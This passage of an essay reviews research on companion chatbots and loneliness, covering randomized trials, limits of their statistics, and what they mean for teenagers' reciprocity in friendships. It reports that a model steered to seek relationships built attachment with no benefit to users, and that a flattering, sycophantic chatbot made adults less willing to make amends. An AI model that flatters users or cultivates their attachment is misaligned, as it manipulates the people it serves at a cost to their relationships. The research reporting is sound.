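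People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so this result does not prove that heavy use makes people lonely, although some commentators cite it as proof. Somebody whose relationship breaks up in the second week, for example, will probably talk to the chatbot more, and would probably be lonelier at the end even without it. The trial's best-known finding therefore has the same three possible explanations as the survey findings. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial also cannot show whether having one is better or worse than not having one.

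In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 adults spent ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or, as a control, playing word games. Talking to the chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships.

This is the most direct test of displacement so far, and it rules out a large effect from a small amount of use. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest harm or benefit. The participants also talked to the companion for only three and a half hours in total, which a teenager who uses one for an hour a day would reach within four days.

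Some participants did think that the companion had affected how they dealt with family and friends. They tended to see it as more human-like, as did people who wanted more social contact. But the study did not randomly assign how human-like the companion seemed, so this result is a correlation too.

In a larger project, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. They ran trials with 3,532 people, some of whom used the adjusted model for a month. The moderately relationship-seeking version was the most appealing and produced the most attachment. Participants came to see relationship-seeking AI more as a friend than as a tool, but a month of use brought no discernible benefit to their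 psychological or social health.

Because the researchers assigned the model's behaviour at random, the attachment found in this trial can be attributed to that behaviour. This suggests that the friendly style most adolescents preferred on paper could create a bond in practice. The trial found no benefit, but this null result should not be treated as evidence of harm. Together, the two findings cast doubt on the hope that people who grow fond of a chatbot must be getting something lasting from it.

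Antipov reports that in another experiment, at the University of British Columbia, talking with other students reduced students' loneliness by about 9%, while talking with a chatbot reduced it by about 2%. On these figures, the chatbot's effect on a student depends on what it replaced. It helped a little if the student would otherwise have been alone, but a student who would otherwise have been texting a classmate lost most of the possible benefit. A trial can therefore find that chatbots are harmless on average even though some users gain and others lose.

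Results from these trials may not hold for teenagers. An adult who works from home can let a friendship lapse without noticing, while school puts teenagers among their peers for most of the day, which may protect them. But a 13-year-old is still learning how to keep a friend, which most adults in the trials had learned before they used a companion chatbot. Researchers could hardly assign AI companions to children who don't have one, though they could ask teenagers who already use one to stop for a month and compare them with those who continue. Some would probably drop out, since 42% of children who used AI daily said in Common Sense Media's spring survey that a month without it would be somewhat or very hard.

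### Loneliness and hours with friends are not reciprocity

These researchers usually measure outcomes such as loneliness, wellbeing and time spent with friends, none of which directly measures reciprocity. A boy who is lonely because he has just changed schools may still return every favour, and a girl who spends 20 hours a week with friends may always let them pay for her cinema ticket.

Ratings of friendship quality come closer to measuring reciprocity, but Gallup's measure covers support and closeness as only one of the two friends sees them. A teenager who receives a lot of support and gives none might rate the friendship very highly. To find out whether the support is mutual, researchers would have to ask the other friend.

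Companion use might make a teenager slower to apologise, or quicker to expect an answer at midnight, without changing how lonely they are or how much time they spend with friends. The sycophancy experiments give some reason to expect this, since a single conversation made adults less willing to make amends, but three weeks with a flattering chatbot did not reduce the time they spent with people. Companion use could also take an hour a week away from friends without harming reciprocity, if the teenager listens as well as talks during the rest of their time together.
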